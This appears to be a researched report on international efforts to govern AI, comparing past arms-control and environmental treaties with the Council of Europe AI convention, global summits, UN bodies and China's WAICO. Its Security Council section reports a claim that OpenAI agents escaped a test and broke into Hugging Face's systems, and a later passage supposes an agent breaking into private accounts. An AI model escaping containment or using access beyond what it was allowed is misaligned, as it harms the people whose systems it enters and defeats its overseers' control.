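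*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a catastrophe, without knowing exactly how much was enough. Taken with earlier experiments, the results suggest that fear makes people cooperate only if they know the danger point to within somewhere between 10% and 30%. Researchers don't agree on whether AI has such a point, or on how to measure the distance to it.

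### Six negotiations

| Agreement | Talks on the text | In force | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 to 1949 | Never | Soviet Union |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 to 1968 | 1970 | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to September 1987 | January 1989 | None now; China and India at first |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 to September 1996 | Never | Several required states, including the United States, China and India |
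| Landmine ban | October 1996 to September 1997 | March 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 to May 2025; annex unfinished | Not yet open for signature | United States |

The dates make some of these treaties look quicker to conclude than they were. For example, governments had been discussing the ozone layer for several years before they began work on the Montreal Protocol, and had agreed on a framework convention in 1985.

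### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. According to OSTI's *International Control*, Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, had added a demand that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment and that no member of the UN Security Council be able to veto that punishment.

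The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, New York Herald Tribune). The Soviet delegate objected to losing the veto, but his government had other reasons to refuse. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb during the talks, with the help of espionage. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister may not have thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

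The Soviet government probably saw itself in an unequal prisoner's dilemma. Under the Baruch Plan, the Americans would have kept their bombs for a while and their knowledge permanently, but the Soviet Union could catch up if it built its own bomb. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode, finds that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that some of this support may be cynical.

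AI differs from the atomic bomb in two ways, one of which could make agreement harder and the other easier. The world had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city before diplomats tried to control it, and BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may give no such demonstration. But neither superpower worried that its own bombs would escape its control. If leaders come to believe that their own AI could, they will have a reason for restraint that Stalin lacked.

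The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because it required little of the two superpowers. After China tested a bomb in 1964, both wanted to stop more countries from getting one. The treaty let the five states that had already tested keep their weapons, while the other signatories promised not to acquire any. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Many also had an American or Soviet security guarantee. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would similarly attract signatories to an AI treaty by offering a joint research laboratory or a share of AI's benefits.

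France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. India objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, Pakistan would not join while India stayed out, and Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many officials predicted in the 1960s.

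A similar AI treaty would bind the countries furthest from building dangerous systems and let the United States and China keep racing. MIRI, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, rejects the comparison for much the same reason. Nuclear weapons also require special materials and plants that others can observe. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so monitoring one would expose secrets about the other.

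### Trade penalties and required ratifiers

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and air conditioners. It has done better than any other treaty on this list. It started with 24 countries in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

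Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped buying CFCs from outsiders and later stopped selling to them. Few outsiders could make enough CFCs for themselves, so staying out meant running short. Barrett credits the threat of these trade restrictions with deterring free-riding. The restrictions also kept manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty.

The trade penalty was only part of the reason states joined. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. This made the penalty credible, because members lost little by refusing to trade in chemicals they were already giving up. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' switch to substitutes.

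With AI, the equivalent penalty would be to cut outsiders off from advanced chips or the best models. This could work on many countries, but it would cost the suppliers a large and growing business, while CFCs were a small one. The United States also controls most of what members could withhold, so the threat would be weakest against the United States itself, one of the two countries that most need to accept limits. Chemical companies soon had safe substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has one for the most capable AI.

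The Montreal Protocol and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also had very different participation thresholds. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. No country used a third of these chemicals, so none could block the treaty alone.

The test ban instead cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. The list was meant to include every country that might build a bomb, but it gave each of them a veto. India, which wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, objected to being on the list and refused to sign. Pakistan would not sign without India. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and many observers think China is waiting for the United States to ratify. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have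 ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature.

The test ban has had some effect, although it has not entered into force. Most nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time it opened for signature, and in the 20 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. The treaty organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect most tests. An AI treaty in the same position would probably achieve less, because a training run produces no seismic signal that other countries can measure.

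Even a threshold based on states' share of the world's AI computing power could give one state a veto over whether an AI treaty takes effect. So much of that computing power is in the United States that any threshold above about a quarter of the total would require American ratification. That may be right for a treaty to limit training, which would achieve little without the United States, but it would be a mistake for an agreement that other states could usefully apply among themselves.

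### Agreements without the great powers

Canada avoided a veto over the landmine ban by moving negotiations out of the UN's disarmament talks, where any state could block a decision. In October 1996 it invited willing governments to finish a treaty within 14 months, and 122 governments signed it in December 1997. The United States wanted an exception for the mines that protect South Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out because they considered mines too militarily useful to give up.

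The Mine Ban Treaty changed the behavior of some states that did not join. The US military largely stopped using anti-personnel mines, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared. But a rival outside the treaty can affect whether members stay. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had left by early 2026 because of the threat from Russia, which had not joined.

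Countries that gave up landmines made their own territory safer by clearing the mines already there. A country with no leading AI company gets no such benefit from promising not to train the most capable models, because it would face almost the same danger from American or Chinese systems as before.

Most governments supported the WHO Pandemic Agreement, but negotiations were still slow. Member states agreed to negotiate in December 2021, during a pandemic that had already killed millions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that they held 13 formal rounds of talks and then approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Some abstaining states worried about sovereignty, although the text gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. The United States, which was leaving WHO, did not vote.

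Governments got that far by leaving the hardest question to an annex, which still has to settle how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. Developing countries want binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The African Group wants to require manufacturers to sign agreements before they get access to any material (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*).

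The ninth round of talks on the annex to the WHO pandemic agreement ended in November 2026 without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more between January and March. If governments meet their new deadline of May 2027, nearly five and a half years will have passed before anyone can sign. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to The Irish Times' *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025).

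An AI agreement open to every state could easily stall over the same kind of exchange, with poorer countries asking for access to models and chips in return for their support. Limits on AI should be even harder to agree on, because no government in the pandemic talks had to stop developing something it thought would give it a decisive military advantage.

### Treaty time and AI time

WHO's members began their talks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The annex was still unfinished in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5.

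A treaty as fast as the quickest in the table would still struggle to keep pace with AI. The Montreal Protocol took about 25 months from the start of formal talks to entry into force, and the landmine ban took 29. If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and moved as quickly, the treaty would take effect between February and June 2029. In the RAND collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Even if his forecast is several years too early, a treaty could arrive too late to shape the first such systems.

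Small groups of states can reach agreement faster. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed in under two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the treaty was in force by October. But they had been negotiating on and off since 1958, and they finished quickly because they left out underground tests, which they could not agree on how to inspect. France and China did not join and went on testing in the atmosphere. The United States and China might settle a narrow AI agreement just as fast, but a limit on training would raise the problem of inspection again.

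Negotiators could also write a treaty that members can update. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without new ratification. An AI treaty with such a clause could set a compute threshold and lower it as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. But governments would have to accept in advance that other states might outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security, and the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto.

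## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries are members. Countries outside Europe have also joined some of its treaties, such as the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

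This treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day. Two years later only the EU had ratified it, and it was not in force.

### Who negotiated it

A preparatory committee started work in 2019 and recommended a binding treaty the following year. A second committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. According to a summary by the Council of Europe, the 46 member states drafted it together with the EU and 11 other states. Five of the 11 were observers at the organisation: Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States. The other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China, India and Russia did not take part.

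Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) gives a detailed account of the talks. It draws on seven anonymous interviews, so some of what follows about who wanted what depends on one or two people's memories.

By his account, the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it instructions in November 2022, because it did not want the treaty to conflict with the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Serious bargaining lasted about a year, from spring 2023 to March 2024, roughly as long as the talks on the landmine ban.

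Germany, France and several other EU countries cared more about attracting many signatories than about a demanding text. They gave up little by accepting a weaker text, since the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. The Biden administration also wanted a flexible treaty, because Congress had not passed a general law on AI and American negotiators did not want to agree to rules before Congress did.

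Representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the full sessions, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

### What the text requires

The convention requires each party to take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must apply principles that include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision.

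Each party must also assess the risks of AI systems and, "where appropriate", require tests before their first use. It must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe calls such bans "red lines" in its summary, but the convention bans no uses itself, and a government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied with the article.

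Many of the other duties are also loosely worded. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, a commentary by British barristers, finds that the convention mostly uses the language of encouragement and promotion, and creates few precise legal rights. The convention also creates no new human rights. Hoxtell still sees some practical use in it, because judges could rely on it when they apply existing rights to AI.

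How much a party has to do depends on who is using or building the AI:

| Activity | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| Use by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
| Other activity by companies | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles or by "other appropriate measures" |
| Protection of national security | Nothing under the convention, on the understanding that the activity respects international law and democratic institutions |
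| National defence | Nothing; the convention does not cover it |
| Research and development on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law; some duties to share information remain |

A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, would monitor how the convention is working. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference could help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the text, but it would have no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. Each party would have to name its own independent body to oversee compliance.

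### The clauses on companies and national security

Negotiators argued over whether the convention should cover private companies unless a government chose to exempt them (an opt-out) or only if a government chose to include them (an opt-in).

The EU wanted the opt-out, which was closer to the AI Act. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. Law partly constrained the American negotiators, since President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies and he could not impose much more on companies without Congress.

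Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed. The final text is a little stronger than an opt-in, because every party must address the risks from companies and declare publicly how it will do so. The EU obtained the declaration requirement. But the convention sets no minimum for the "other appropriate measures", so a government could probably comply by citing voluntary guidelines or existing laws.

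Unlike the EU, the United States wanted the convention to cover national security, so that governments could not use security as an excuse for abusing rights. A civil society representative told Hoxtell that American officials also hoped to keep out countries such as China, which would be unlikely to accept this requirement. But EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The United States eventually gave way.

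The United States and EU governments both contributed to the convention's gaps, since the United States got the flexibility on companies and EU governments got the security exemption.

The exemption for research caused less argument than the other two, but it may matter more for advanced AI. Civil society groups wanted obligations to start at the design stage. Governments agreed on the exemption because they broadly opposed binding rules on research, which they feared would slow innovation.

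Campaigners were unhappy with the result. The group AlgorithmWatch had warned that leaving companies out would "send a dangerous signal", and had also criticised the security exemption. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the choice states have over companies a "get-out clause" and doubts that later talks at the United Nations will produce a binding treaty.

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but let governments adapt them to their own legal systems. The justice minister of North Macedonia welcomed that flexibility when his country signed in May 2026, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

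American negotiators argued that they could sign only if states could choose whether to opt in to covering companies, so the United States probably would not have signed a treaty that covered companies by default. But the benefit of its signature depended on whether it ratified the treaty.

### Signatures and ratifications

On 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database:

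| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States, European Union |
| November 2024 | Montenegro |
| February 2025 | Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein |
| March to September 2025 | Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania |

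Six of the 11 outside states that helped negotiate the text have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the day after the Dutch list, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

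The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, because the EU signed on their behalf. The three will therefore almost certainly have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

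The EU took 20 months to ratify, although it had to change very little. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. By mid-March 2026 the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The final decision lay with the Council of the EU, and the EU deposited its ratification on 15 May. The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act.

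Only two other signatories have made such a declaration. Norway promised to apply the principles directly to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The remaining signatories do not have to make a declaration until they ratify.

Five ratifications is a very low threshold for entry into force. The landmine ban needed 40 and still took effect 15 months after it opened for signature. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, suggests two reasons for the delay in the convention's entry into force. The first is that ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. The second is that entry into force would start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which might gradually turn vague principles into firmer expectations.

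Portfolio also reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting it as soon as they sign, and ratifying brings them little more. That seems a good explanation of the slow pace of ratification. The convention has few determined opponents, but hardly any government has an urgent reason to ratify it.

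Hoxtell expected in November 2025 that enough signatories would eventually ratify. This still seems likely, because four small or medium-sized states would be enough.

### The American signature

The United States was still on the list of signatories in October 2026, but its signature now has little practical value. One of Hoxtell's interviewees, who represented a government in the negotiations, thought it highly unlikely that the Trump administration would ratify the convention. The convention's most important compromise was also made to accommodate American policy under Biden, and President Trump has since rescinded the executive order that American negotiators used as a guide to what they could accept.

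The signature still obliges the United States not to defeat the convention's object and purpose, but this constrains it little because the convention leaves so much to each government's discretion. A later president could seek ratification without asking the other parties to renegotiate the text.

### Whether it could restrain advanced AI

The convention would do almost nothing to slow or limit the development of advanced AI, even if every signatory ratified it. It sets no compute threshold, requires no licences and gives no one the power to stop a training run. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, which usually covers a company training a new model. Once the company releases the model, its government can choose how to address the risks. The convention does not apply to work for national defence.

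Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that took part in the talks, but industry attendance at the full sessions fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Hoxtell explains that American companies expected no new rules from the convention, and European ones would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

A government that wanted to do more could find some support in the text. An AI system that might kill many people threatens human rights, so a party could treat strict controls on such systems as part of its duty to address risks from companies. The research exemption also has limits. If a developer tested an AI agent on the open internet and the agent could break into people's private accounts, the convention would probably cover the test. Parties must also, "as appropriate", share information about serious risks to human rights and democracy, including risks that come up in research.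 They could use this duty to set up a modest system for warning each other about incidents. But no party could make another accept its broad reading of these clauses.

The convention also gives states very little incentive to join or stay. Parties get no trade benefits, chips or access to models, and states outside it face no penalty. A party can leave with about three months' notice. The main reward for joining is a seat in the Conference of the Parties, which could attract governments that want to influence how others interpret the rules. That may be enough for a treaty that requires so little of its members, but it would not persuade the United States or China to give up an advantage in AI.

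China cannot join the convention yet. States that did not help to negotiate it must wait until it is in force, and the existing parties must then agree unanimously to invite them, so a single party could keep China out. These rules are narrower than Hoxtell's description of the convention as open to any state. They also apply to Brazil, Chile and South Korea, which have shown interest in the Council of Europe's work on AI, so the slow ratifications are delaying wider membership too.

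Governments could use the convention as the basis for a stricter agreement. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, which could include a protocol on advanced AI. Amending the convention would require every party's acceptance, but a separate protocol could bind only the states that joined it. Those states would still need to agree on binding rules for companies and research, which governments avoided in the original talks. The United States would also have to join for the protocol to cover most of the leading developers.

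## Agreements open to every state

The Council of Europe's convention restricts who can join, but governments have also tried to include every state from the start, through global AI summits, the United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai. None of these efforts has yet limited what a company or a government may build.

### The summit declarations

Britain hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more had followed by early 2026. Each produced a non-binding text.

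| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | Who did not | What the texts asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No country that attended | Identify and study the risks of advanced AI together; develop policies at home |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU | China | Link national AI safety institutes; work out when a model's risks become severe |
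| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, United Kingdom | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 to 89 countries, including the United States and China | Pakistan, among others | Widen access to AI; share tools and benchmarks voluntarily |

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. Both the United States and China accepted that wording. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should have a role in testing new models before release.

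Leaders from the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea signed a joint text in Seoul. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, perhaps partly because it had no part in the leaders' text. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made separate safety promises in Seoul.

The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) treats that speech as the moment the Trump administration changed course.

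Reports differ on how many governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The National (2026) counted 86 countries, Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations combined, and EnterpriseAM, citing the Indian government's press office, gave 89 countries and two organisations. The first two figures agree if Fortune's 88 included two organisations, and the third may include late signatures. According to AllMind, a financial news service, Pakistan was not on the list.

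The declaration that the United States signed in New Delhi mostly concerned access to AI. It encouraged poorer countries to adopt the technology, which suited a government that wanted to sell it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said at the summit that he wanted the world to use American chips and models. Signing the declaration did not mean that the United States now supported global rules on AI.

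Between 2023 and 2026 the number of signatories roughly tripled, while safety went from the main subject to part of one theme out of seven. Brookings sees the Paris and New Delhi summits as a clear move away from governance and safety, towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. The change of American government and the French and Indian hosts' wish for investment probably contributed more to this shift than wider membership did. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, possibly in July, according to IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals.

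### The military AI pledge

A separate series of summits deals with AI in warfare. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final pledge, as Asia Financial reports. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

The pledge contains 20 principles but imposes no legal duties. Signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they support clear chains of command, risk assessments, and thorough testing and training. They also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

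About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer text in Seoul in 2024. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had also made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. If he is right, a treaty with the same principles would have even fewer signatories unless it gave states a way to check each other's compliance.

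### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two AI initiatives without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss what to do. Neither covers military AI or can make rules.

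The United States objected strongly when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, but the Assembly approved them overwhelmingly, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Because the Assembly decides by majority, a single government could not stop the panel.

The panel may still make an agreement easier to reach if it reduces uncertainty about AI's dangers, since that kind of uncertainty discouraged cooperation in the experiments on averting a catastrophe. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that international agreements first require a shared assessment of the risks. But developers hold much of the best evidence about their own models, and the panel cannot force them to disclose it.

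### The Security Council and the American refusal

Unlike the General Assembly, the 15-member Security Council can impose legal duties on every UN member without a treaty that they must sign or ratify. It did this in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. In theory, this is the fastest way to make a worldwide rule on AI, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a resolution.

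The council first discussed AI in 2023. On 23 September 2026 France convened a meeting at which the heads of two leading American developers asked for international rules:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate models and verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).
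- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels through which governments and companies could share them, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

These requests cover incident warnings, testing and a ban on one use, but not limits on training. The ban might add less than it seems to, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. The ban would newly require governments to make companies build safeguards into their models. Both men said their companies would slow down if they saw a danger, though ABC News noted that each had released a new model within about a week of calling for a more careful pace.

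At the meeting, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described how OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Indian Express, he said that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the new UN panel, called the dangers "real and imminent".

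France called for an international framework to regulate AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave public safety to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and wanted equal attention to development and security.

The United States opposed any global regulatory body. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said the United States was well ahead of China and intended to remain so. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the council that international bodies should share best practices and help countries build their own expertise.

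Chatham House explains the American position by noting that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. It also doubts that China would accept checks that give outsiders access to secret model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods. If so, China gave up little when Fu Cong expressed support, because it could endorse global cooperation in general terms while the United States took the blame for blocking anything stricter.

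Trump's refusal concerns worldwide regulation and does not rule out every agreement. He discussed AI with Xi Jinping at the White House the next day. But while the refusal lasts, the Security Council cannot require anything of AI developers.

Miliband also said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so it is not open to every state, but the United States and China both belong. It works by consensus and produces declarations. Members can sometimes go ahead without one of the others, as they did in 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit in South Africa and the others adopted a declaration anyway. If the United States stayed out of a declaration on AI, the text would lack the support of the government that matters most. A British proposal on incident reports or shared testing would have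 a better chance than one on regulation, since both could fit Kratsios's description of useful cooperation.

### Autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not every military drone is autonomous and not every autonomous weapon uses AI.

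The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Before the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on what a new instrument might contain, but not on whether it should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed starting formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the idea. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that diplomats told reporters some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

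After arguing through the night over a few words, the parties gave the expert group two more years. The group is to develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who founded an advocacy group on international law, thought the parties had only put off the decision for two more years, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both views have some merit. The experts now have to draft an instrument, not just hold more discussions. But even if they recommend a binding protocol, all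 the parties would have to accept it and enough of them would then have to ratify it, so binding rules look unlikely before 2029.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 of them supported a call in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument. Canada took the landmine talks outside the UN, but the General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by majority vote. Two earlier cases show what might follow:

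- In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where 154 states voted for it. China joined in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified, and Trump announced in 2019 that it would not.
- In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 2021, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

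A majority vote on autonomous weapons would probably produce a treaty fairly soon. The main military powers would probably stay out at first, and they might never join if the treaty required them to give up a weapon they value.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government has instead chosen to build a new organisation and invite others to join: the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding treaty in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Lists in The Asset and Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed* name the first 29, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that signed two weeks later.

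| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
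| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify the treaty, which the Standing Committee of its legislature approved on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. The ministry's spokesman still spoke of preparing the organisation and getting it running, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), so it was probably not yet operating.

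The founding treaty sets broad aims, which China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists as international cooperation and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". RCC, a regional body for communications, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that the organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (2026) adds training for developing countries and coordination with the UN, and says the organisation will have a council and a secretariat. None of these functions would limit the training of advanced AI.

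None of the three accounts gives the voting rule or the number of ratifications needed for the treaty to enter into force. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the African and Asian members together could outvote China on a technical standard. If the organisation works by consensus, China could block any standard its companies dislike, but every other member would have the same power to block standards.

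No Western country has signed, and India is the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that hasn't. India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to poor relations between India and China. Many others also held back, since 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference that followed the signing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). But some members have also joined European or American agreements. Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's convention, and Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains.

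### Development or Chinese influence

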